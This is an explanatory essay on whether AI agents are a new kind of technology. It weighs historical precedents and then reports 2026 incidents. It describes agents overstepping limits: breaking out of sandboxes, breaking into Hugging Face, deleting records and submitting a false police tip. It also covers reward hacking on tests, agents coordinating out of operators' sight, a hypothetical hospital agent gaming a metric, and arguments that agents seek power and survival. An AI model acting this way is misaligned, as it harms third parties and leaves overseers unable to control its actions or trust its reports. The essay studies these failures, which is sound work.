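People who make the argument today disagree about which property of AI matters most. The historian Yuval Noah Harari emphasises choice. At Davos in January, he called AI "not just another tool" but an agent, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He compared it to a knife that decides for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. As a historical precedent, he cited Vortigern, a fifth-century British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies, after which the mercenaries took over the country.

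Geoffrey Hinton emphasises subgoals, the intermediate aims that a system needs to complete a long task. In an interview published as Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), his example was a traveller from Switzerland to North America, who first has to get to an airport. Power helps with almost any goal, and a system that is switched off can't achieve any, so Hinton expects capable agents to seek both power and survival. He also points out that developers can run many copies of one neural network on different data and combine what the copies learn, whereas people have to explain things to each other. He puts the chance of a catastrophe for humanity within 20 years at about 20%, but calls such numbers "gut feelings". After agents escaped their test environments in 2026, he predicted that smarter systems would have "more and more ability to escape control", as Egan reports in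 *Godfather of AI*.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Yoshua Bengio, who led the international safety report, explains how two stages of training could produce such behaviour without anyone intending it. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, including their own survival. Reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training, then makes behaviour that earned a reward more likely, and staying in operation helps achieve almost any rewarded result. Bengio says words such as "seek" are shorthand for this mechanism, as when people say a plant seeks sunlight.

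The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, says in his talk *AI* (2024) that people have power over the world because of their intelligence, and asks how they could keep power forever over more intelligent machines. He thinks giving a machine a fixed objective is a mistake because people seldom state completely what they want. He wants machines to serve human interests but remain uncertain what those interests are, which would give them a reason to accept being switched off.

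For example, suppose a machine estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If the machine goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner stops the plan only when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6. Deferring to the owner is better, but the advantage disappears if the machine becomes certain that the plan is good, or if the owner judges badly. Russell admitted in 2024 that machines of this kind were some way from replacing products such as ChatGPT.

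More recently Russell has warned of a "loss-of-control transition", after which "we no longer have a say in what happens". Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, quotes his view that an earlier point matters too, when less time is left before that transition than is needed to solve the problem of control. Most of the people Russell talks to think the earlier point has already passed.

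Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic still, as the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes clear. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 3*, they say that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers towards an outcome and adapts when it meets obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. They treat wanting as a matter of degree, and *The Road to Wanting*, also on the book's website, compares thermostats with wasps, which can deal with a much wider range of problems. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that AIs are "grown rather than crafted", so their makers have little ability to determine what they will pursue.

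The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that AI differs in kind whether or not it has goals or consciousness, because it may eventually do every job, including any new jobs it creates. Cars, by contrast, changed transport but not how people make coffee. The historian Matthew Lowenstein offers horses as a precedent. Early railways increased the demand for horses, which hauled goods where the tracks did not go. The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States peaked at over 25 million around 1920 and fell to roughly 3 million by 1970, after machines had become better at almost everything horses did. But people, unlike horses, can vote and write laws, so the comparison leaves out most of what they could do about AI.

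People who believe that AI differs in kind can still draw on some precedents. Russell wants AI to become much more like aviation and nuclear power, with developers proving before release that a system will not, for example, copy itself without permission or break into other computers. He thinks AI's differences make strict approval more necessary.

### A scanner and an agent compared

These arguments rely on six separate properties. A CT scanner has hardly any of them.

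| Property | CT scanner | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing its own steps | Staff choose the settings; some scanners adjust the beam to the patient's size within set limits | The model's outputs determine each step, within the permissions it has |
| Pursuing a goal by unforeseen means | Has no goal, but can break down or carry out a wrong setting | Training rewards results, so it can reinforce a route that nobody thought of |
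| Responding to tests or correction | Gives a test object the same beam as a patient of the same size | Signs of a test or a planned shutdown can enter its input and change its output |
| Copying itself cheaply | Cannot; a second scanner costs about as much as the first | Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run another copy, and an agent with access to both might do so |
| Working across all fields | Makes images of the inside of the body | Can attempt most work that people do on a computer |
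| Helping to build its successor | Does not | Can write code and run experiments for AI developers |

The CT overdoses at Cedars-Sinai occurred after staff changed a scanner's settings, and none of the distinctive properties of AI agents contributed to them. In a hypothetical contrasting case, a hospital asks an AI agent to clear its overdue scan reports by Monday and forbids it to alter patient records. On Sunday, 40 reports are still missing because the radiologist who has to sign them is ill. The agent finds a maintenance program that can edit records and uses it to mark the 40 scans as cancelled, which reduces the number of overdue reports to zero.

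A medical physicist could have predicted the overdoses exactly by calculating the dose from the new settings before the first scan. The hospital in the second case could have foreseen that an agent might clear the list without getting the scans read, and the developer could have warned that models sometimes take shortcuts. But neither was likely to foresee this particular shortcut unless someone had checked what the maintenance program could do.

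The scanner displayed the dose each time and overexposed about one patient every two days, so staff had many chances to notice. The agent's shortcut changes the number managers watch, so the problem looks solved. To discover it, someone would have to compare the scans performed with the reports signed, or read the access log.

Any technician who understood the fault could have stopped the overdoses by restoring the old settings. The hospital could stop the agent just as easily by withdrawing its access, but the agent might make the 40 changes in only seconds. The hospital would have done better to block access to the maintenance program in advance, or to make the records system require a person's approval before cancelling scans.

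A real model has also completed a task in an unexpected way, though not a forbidden one. In a test, OpenAI's o1 had to break into computers to retrieve files, but the programmers had failed to start one of the servers. The model found an open port and started the server itself, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*.

### Earlier technologies that spread or acted by themselves

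People have used living things that copy themselves as technologies. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. It killed over 99% of infected rabbits at first, but within a few years milder strains had spread and surviving rabbits had become more resistant. In 1952 a French physician infected two rabbits to clear his estate. The virus spread through much of western Europe and killed perhaps 90% of France's wild rabbits within about two years. One person had released something that could multiply, cross borders and evolve, and nobody could recall it. Most other species were safe only because the virus infects mainly rabbits and hares.

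Software that spreads by itself has existed for decades. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers by exploiting known flaws and guessing passwords. It checked whether a computer already had a copy, but administrators could block it by faking a yes, so Morris made it install another copy one time in seven anyway. This was far too often, and the extra copies slowed machines to a halt. A common estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

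The Morris worm had only a few fixed methods of entry, so programmers could study them and repair the flaws it used within days. A court convicted Morris, and the US Defense Department paid for an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University. An AI agent that could find new flaws after each repair would be much harder to remove.

Automated trading is the best precedent for Wiener's worry about speed. On 6 May 2010, a US fund company used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company set the program to account for 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. According to a joint report by US securities and futures regulators, high-frequency traders' programs bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. In what became known as the flash crash, the Dow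 Jones share index fell almost 1,000 points, to about 9% below its opening level, before recovering most of the loss. The recovery began after the futures exchange's computers automatically stopped trading for five seconds.

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still contained an old program, which the new instructions accidentally activated, and it sent millions of orders to the market. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before trading opened, but nobody acted on them. The firm first tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which made it worse. Regulators fined Knight $12 million under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market.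 Automatic checks and pauses are probably the most useful lesson for AI agents, because they work at machine speed.

Corporations are the closest precedent, although they are not machines. A corporation can own property, make contracts and outlive its founders. It pursues goals by methods its shareholders never considered, works in any field and sets up new companies. Some corporations also behave differently under inspection. Volkswagen, for example, sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

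Legislatures and courts took centuries to develop accounts, audits, directors' duties and the power to dissolve a company, and these controls still often fail. They rely heavily on corporations acting through people, who can refuse an order, report a crime or go to prison. An AI agent has no such people, and could work far faster than a company's staff.

### Whether the combination is new

None of the six properties is entirely new. Samuel's program chose its own moves and found strategies he had not foreseen, the Morris worm copied itself easily, and Volkswagen's software behaved differently during emissions tests. Corporations work across all fields, and engineers have long used computers to design faster ones.

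The combination is new, and it matters because the earlier cases each lacked some of these properties, which helped to limit the damage. The myxoma virus could not infect people. The worm could not find another way into computers, and the trading programs operated in a market that someone could pause. An agent that could copy itself, find new methods and work in any field would have none of these limits. But an agent can have all six properties in a weak form and still be easy to control, so the list is a guide to what to watch for and doesn't prove that people are already losing control.

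### Replies to the argument

One reply is that autonomy comes in degrees, and that developers and operators choose the degree. The imaginary hospital could have prevented the false cancellations with an ordinary restriction. Bengio agrees that misbehaviour by AI agents is not inevitable and thinks effective governance and a different training method could correct it.

But those who make this choice face pressure from competitors. Gardels quotes Russell's view that investors would fire a chief executive who refused to release another system until the control problem was solved. Operators may also grant more autonomy than they realise, as the hospital did by leaving the maintenance program accessible to the agent.

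Another objection is that calling AI an agent hides the companies responsible for it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2010 that people should not think of robots as persons, because their makers and owners are responsible for what they do. Bengio anticipates this objection and says his choice of words does not absolve developers. A Canadian case from 2024 shows that the danger is real. Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers, and the airline suggested that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected it, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

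Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, try to avoid this problem while still treating some AI systems as actors in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. They say that calling a system an actor describes what it does and does not make it a legal person. They argue that earlier technologies mainly amplified the power of existing actors, whereas some AI systems exercise power themselves, including programs that screen job applicants and approve loans. These are weak examples of independent power, because an employer or bank chose to use the program and can stop using it.

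The third reply, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that intelligence alone does not confer power. The history of trading software supports them. Knight's program had little or no intelligence, and it lost $460 million because the firm had connected it to a stock market. This makes access at least as important as intelligence, which is encouraging because operators can limit access. It also means a system does not have to be superintelligent to do great damage. But intelligence can help a system gain access, for instance by finding security flaws or persuading people, so the reply becomes weaker as models improve at both.

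### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines undermine the usual way of assigning blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can fairly blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could know how it would behave and had enough control over it.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict.
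3. In some cases, therefore, nobody had enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame, and blaming the machine makes no sense.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill. Robert Sparrow similarly argued in 2007 that using autonomous weapons would be wrong because nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths they caused.

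Deborah Johnson, who studies the ethics of technology, replied in 2015 that such a gap would come from human decisions about how to design machines and assign duties, and that people could decide differently. The philosopher Daniel Tigard went further and argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that people already have flexible ways to hold one another accountable when control is incomplete.

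The hospital example supports the critics. Nobody could have predicted the exact shortcut, but the managers knew they were giving an agent a target and access to a hospital's computers. They could fairly be held responsible for failing to check its permissions and for trusting the count. Matthias's argument is stronger when everyone took reasonable precautions and an agent still found a harmful way to reach its target.

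Even then, compensation does not require blame. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from an English mill owner's new reservoir burst into disused mine shafts beneath it and flooded a neighbour's mine. The owner had not known about the shafts and had hired competent people to build the reservoir, but the House of Lords made him pay. He was liable because he had kept something on his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. A legislature could make the operators of autonomous agents liable on the same basis. Victims would be paid only if they could find an operator with enough money or insurance, which would be difficult if the agent ran on an open-weight model that a stranger had downloaded.

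## How historical comparisons go wrong

Anyone who uses a precedent assumes that two cases are alike in the respects that matter. A court that applied *Rylands v Fletcher* to an AI agent, for example, would assume that an agent escapes its operator's control in much the same way as water escapes from a reservoir. Sceptics think people judge such similarities badly, and that the history of technology is varied enough to support almost any conclusion about AI.

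### Choosing by resemblance

In experiments published in 1980 and 1983, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays, when any beam strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The answer is to aim several weak beams from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About 10% of students found it unaided. Others first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. About 30% of them solved the problem without prompting, and about 75% did when the experimenter told them to use the story. Most could apply the comparison, but few noticed it unprompted, because a war story does not look like a medical problem. Later research found more generally that surface features largely determine which earlier case people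 remember, and that people pay more attention to its underlying structure only once they have it in mind.

Political leaders choose precedents in a similar way, according to the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong. For *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam, he interviewed senior officials and read declassified documents. He found that three comparisons mattered most: Munich, where Britain gave in to Hitler's demands in 1938; Korea, where the United States fought a communist invasion from 1950; and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954. In *Beware of Munich* (2021), Khong quotes a note that President Johnson wrote to himself: "To give in = another Munich." Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told Johnson that giving in would not be another Munich.

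Korea and Vietnam looked alike because both were Asian countries with a communist north and a non-communist south. George Ball, a senior diplomat, pointed out in 1964 that the Korean War had begun with an open invasion, that the United States had fought it under a United Nations mandate, and that South Korea had a stable government. None of this was true of Vietnam. Ball's colleagues heard these objections but continued to rely on the comparison.

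Leaders might use analogies only to defend what they already want to do. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* takes roughly this view, that people who use historical analogies typically already have a motive. Khong's best evidence against it is that the Korean comparison explains details of how Johnson chose to fight in Vietnam. China had entered the Korean War when American troops advanced north. Johnson's advisers feared the same would happen in Vietnam, so they preferred gradual escalation to the heaviest attacks. An analogy that served only to justify the war would not have affected the choice between military plans.

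In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, proposed two steps to prevent misleading comparisons. Before drawing a lesson, officials should write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they presume. Then they should list the similarities and differences between the present and the past case.

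One of their examples was the swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died in February, officials thought of the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people. They knew the virus had infected soldiers at one base and seemed related to the 1918 virus. It was unclear whether it would spread, and they presumed it might be as deadly. An important difference from 1918 was that doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many of its victims. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and stopped in December after some developed a rare paralysing illness.

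The same lists would help anyone who wants AI companies to pause as biologists did in 1974. It is known that only a few companies train the most capable models, but unclear whether foreign rivals would stop too. Anyone proposing the pause also presumes that researchers could learn enough during a short pause to resume safely, an assumption that is easy to overlook in calls for another Asilomar. But the lists do not show which difference matters most, and someone who has already decided can fill them in to support that decision.

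### Metaphors that affect the law

A comparison that judges adopt can remain in force for decades. In 1928 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal agents had not violated the Constitution by tapping a bootlegger's telephone without a warrant. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that the wires outside a man's house were no more part of it than the highways they ran along, so the agents had not searched anything. The Court held this view until 1967.

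In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists 55 ways people have described AI, including as a brain, an alien, a slave, a weapon and the new electricity. Each description draws attention to different policies. People who call AI a product tend to think of product-safety law, which may miss risks that arise during development. People who call it a weapon are more likely to think about stopping its spread.

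Maas also gives examples of metaphors that influenced policy. For over a decade the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space. This description supported the creation of US Cyber Command and affected how lawyers applied international law to hacking. In the mid-2000s, American courts tended to compare search engines with newspaper editors. In 2007, for example, a federal court in Delaware dismissed a man's claim that Google had to carry his advertisements, citing an earlier decision that a state could not force a newspaper to print replies from politicians. The court case is better evidence of a metaphor's influence because the judge's reasoning is on record, whereas the military might have set up a cyber command whatever it called the internet.

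Similar disputes over AI are still open. Section 230, a US law, protects online services from liability for what their users post. Maas explains that if courts compare chatbots with search engines, AI companies might share some of that protection. If courts instead decide that a chatbot creates its own content, its maker could be liable for the chatbot's false statements.

Some metaphors include factual claims that people can check. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their training pictures. Critics replied that the models do not store such copies, and proposed comparing them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Metaphors have a limited effect on opinion. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing more often than people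 who read about it as a "virus", though most of the second group favoured it too.

### Opposite lessons from the same history

Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree mostly about how technology changes over time, and less about technical facts. One of their examples is the American historian Henry Adams. He noticed that coal production kept doubling, and in 1904 he proposed a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

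The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a more careful version of this argument. He accepts that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but he expects a new one to replace it each time and improve faster, so that overall progress keeps accelerating. He traces this pattern back to the beginning of the universe and predicts that human and artificial intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s. His argument depends on a successor always arriving and on which milestones he selects. People remember recent inventions in more detail than ancient ones, so a list of important events will usually seem to show acceleration, whether or not there was any.

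Sceptics about AI's dangers also choose historical examples selectively. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* recalls old technological fears that "we chuckle at" now. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, finds that people have repeatedly responded to new technologies, from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, with wonder, then fear, and then laws. He thinks those laws protect established companies and discourage experiments. But some fears were justified. Steam boilers exploded, and thalidomide injured thousands of children.

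Earlier fears about technology may also have been different in kind. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), hardly anyone in the early Industrial Revolution worried that technology would end the world. If so, the mistakes people made about railways are weak evidence about whether that worry is mistaken.

In a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested the claim that past fears proved wrong. They examined 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms and agreed about only four, including the swine flu scare. In many of the rest, the risk was real or the evidence was still unsettled. Their result shows that people who compile lists of false alarms often fail to check them. It does not show how often fears in general are wrong, because they studied only alarms that others had cited.

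Even authors who want to be balanced have to choose their cases. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* uses twentieth-century technologies, while *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) draws on the Industrial Revolution. The red flags in the second title recall an 1865 British law that required someone carrying a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle. Readers will probably conclude that governments act too late if they start with boilers, but that governments go too far if they start with the red flag law.

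### A chance of one in 26

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) claims that every disruptive change in history eventually became governable. It lists seven events, from the invention of writing to the internet, but still says governments should prepare for an AI catastrophe.

The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 general-purpose technologies in 2005, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, if something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If none of the 24 technologies ended civilisation, the chance that the next one will is 1/26, or about 4%.

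The rule starts by treating every possible rate of disaster, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. The record then makes the high rates less believable. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of 24 technologies in a row without a disaster would be only 8% (0.9^24), but if it were 1%, the chance would be 79%. Laplace's formula gives the average of all the possible rates, weighted by how well each one explains the record. This average equals the disaster rate in the list after adding two imaginary technologies, one harmless and one fatal.

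Those two imaginary cases have a large effect. Under the rule, the first technology would have had a 50% chance of being fatal, and the harmless record that followed would have had only a 4% chance of occurring (1/2 × 2/3 × … × 24/25). Someone who thought disasters were rare might instead add 100 imaginary technologies, one of them fatal, and would get a 1/124 (0.8%) chance of disaster for the next technology.

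The rule also assumes that each technology carried the same unknown risk. But the list includes bronze, the computer and lean production (a way of running factories with little stock), and nobody thinks these were equally dangerous. The list was compiled to study economic growth, so it leaves out nuclear weapons. Nanotechnology is on the list, although its effects have hardly begun.

Historical comparisons can also undercount disasters because survivors do the counting. The list includes the three-masted sailing ship, which carried Europeans and their diseases to the Americas. Makrehchi writes that states and markets absorbed the resulting upheaval, but conquest and disease destroyed the Aztec and Inca empires, and by many estimates 80–90% of the indigenous population died within about 150 years. Counting the ship as one disaster doubles the estimate to 2/26, or about 8%.

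If a technology had ended civilisation everywhere, nobody would be left to record it. If each new technology had a 10% chance of being fatal, about 80 of 1,000 worlds would survive 24 technologies. Historians in all 80 would find no fatal technologies in their past and calculate a risk of 4%, less than half the true figure. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this kind of bias an "anthropic shadow". Philosophers dispute how much it matters, since survivors are also more common where the risk is low. Studying near misses can partly correct for the bias, because people survive to record them.

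The choice of reference class, the group of past cases to which AI supposedly belongs, has the largest effect:

| Reference class | Cases | Disasters | Estimate from Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions with a US patent | Over 12 million | 0 | Under 0.00001% |
| General-purpose technologies | 24 | 0 | 4% |
| Technologies that might kill most of humanity (nuclear weapons and engineered diseases) | 2 | 0 | 25% |
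| Arrivals of a more capable kind of human (ours, after which the Neanderthals died out) | 1 | 1 | 67% |

AI could plausibly belong to any of these classes. Choosing one requires deciding what would make AI dangerous, which is the question the calculation was supposed to help answer.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) rejects predictions based on past innovation on the grounds that technology is now changing at an unprecedented speed. That may be true, but it is itself a historical claim and needs evidence.

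A risk can be large even if no one can estimate it reliably. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) imagines government scientists who report a substantial risk that a new technology will cause enormous harm, but cannot give a precise probability. He argues that policymakers should deal with such risks now. He is right that the harm could happen before a reliable estimate is available, but this does not settle how much precaution is justified, given its drawbacks.

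### Studying only disasters, or only successes

People who favour strict rules can make the opposite mistake of concluding from past disasters that governments should always heed early warnings. X-rays, leaded petrol, asbestos and thalidomide all had early critics whom others ignored, but harmless technologies have early critics too. If ten disastrous technologies and 90 harmless ones each had a critic, only 10% of the warnings would be right, but a study of the ten disasters alone would find that every warning was right.

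It is also a mistake to assume that a rule worked because things improved after it. In the United States, about 19 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 1923. The rate had fallen to about 5.5 by 1966, when Congress passed the first major federal car safety law, and to about 1.3 by 2023. It fell by just under 3% a year before the law and by about 2.5% a year afterwards, so the trend alone does not show that the law helped. Better evidence comes from particular measures. Seat belts, which federal standards required in new cars from 1968, nearly halve a front-seat passenger's risk of death when worn.

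It is hard to tell how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today only nine do. The treaty probably helped, but American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme may have helped too. Countries also chose whether to join. Many members had little interest in a bomb, and some countries that wanted one stayed out, so the members' good record partly reflects who signed.

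### What comparisons can still offer

Hatz defends comparing AI to nuclear technology without claiming a close resemblance. In the 43 works she reviewed, she found three uses for the comparison that do not require one.

The nuclear case supplies concepts, such as deterrence. Hatz describes a model that combines ideas from arms races and patent races. In this model, spending on safety can increase total risk because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. Nuclear history also supplies warnings, including the failure of the Baruch Plan. It also widens the range of options people will discuss, because early plans for international control make similar proposals for AI harder to dismiss as absurd.

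A concept can help someone ask a better question, and a past failure can reveal an obstacle that planners might have missed, but neither shows that a policy will work for AI. Hatz acknowledges that the nuclear age happened only once and can't be rerun with one decision changed. Her review also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so it excluded anyone who studied the nuclear case and concluded that it had nothing to teach. Readers therefore can't tell from the review how often the comparison is useful.

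*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, matches precedents to particular features of AI. It compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering by the resources each requires, the security risks it poses and how far people agree about them, whether it has physical parts that someone can control, whether its main users are public or private, and whether the people involved share an interest in governing it.

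Vermeer then suggests different models for different kinds of AI. An international structure like the nuclear one may suit systems that are dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. AI that poses little risk could have light rules like the internet's. For AI that is dangerous but widely accessible, he recommends the approach biologists took to genetic engineering and advises caution about copying the rules for encryption.

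Comparing AI systems by category is more useful than asking whether AI as a whole is like nuclear technology, because people then have to say which similarity they are relying on. For example, Gibbons's objection that a released model does its harm through other people weakens the nuclear precedent much more for open-weight models than for the data centres that train them. But a system can change category quickly. A model that takes thousands of chips to train becomes widely accessible the day its developer publishes the weights.

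Four technologies are also too few to show which features matter. If each of Vermeer's six features could only be present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the four technologies cover at most four of them. Nuclear inspections may have depended on physical material, on agreement about the danger or on the small number of countries involved, and these cases don't show which of these mattered. Although his method can rule out a plan to inspect something with no physical parts, it cannot show that inspections would succeed wherever there is equipment to inspect.

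## Do AI systems stay under their operators' control?

Records of what AI agents did in 2026 are better evidence of whether people control them than historical comparisons, which can't show this. Developers and testers have published a good deal of that evidence. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. An operator can lose one of these abilities and keep another. In the most serious case of the year, agents went far beyond their task and nobody noticed for days, but staff could still shut them down once they knew.

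### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models had fewer safeguards than the company's public products and ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around the restrictions, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this.

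The agents were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym. Earning a high score in a way that the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Most agents had already obtained the answer by cheating, but some had read online that the test also checked how they got it, so they kept going. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

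Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of these agents, almost 60%, joined the attack. Redwood Research adds that the tests had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part. Even if there were only 20,000, the attackers made up 3.5% of the total.

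Some agents declined, and one wrote that the break-in was "clearly unethical". Another wrote that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real systems, then continued after a different agent posted "GO".

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how cheating spreads. When the instructions promised to accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A developer that tests agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how much they will cheat in a group.

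OpenAI had chances to catch the problem earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it traced the intrusion to its own agents. During these tests, OpenAI had not been running monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It now believes that its current monitors, which do this, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

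Training may also have contributed. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Anthropic's cases and a British one

Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real systems without permission. It later found a fourth. In each case the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

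Anthropic first called these cases closer to operational failures, because the models had often described the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that judgment in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added evidence that the systems were real. The model's actions hardly changed until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. An internal research model did stop its attack after recognising that its targets were real, but in most reruns it continued.

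The first search found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the circumstances of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. A model that very rarely acts harmfully on average can therefore do so often in particular circumstances. Anthropic's tests before release had never included the circumstances of this incident.

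The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar experience, although it had deliberately given the agents internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents based on OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions online. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most testing about two months later, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

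### Small incidents on real websites

Agents have also exceeded their permissions in less dramatic ways. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- reaching data that required a fee or an access token
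- getting around the limits of a tool for reading web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact", and it has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Their criticism was fair, because a false tip could send detectives after an innocent person, and Anthropic could not warn the police until it noticed the tip.

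*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents from ordinary users and rates 121 (3.4%) as severe. The complaints are unverified, and people rarely post about an agent that did as they asked, so the collection shows what kinds of failure occur but not how common they are.

### How often agents cheat

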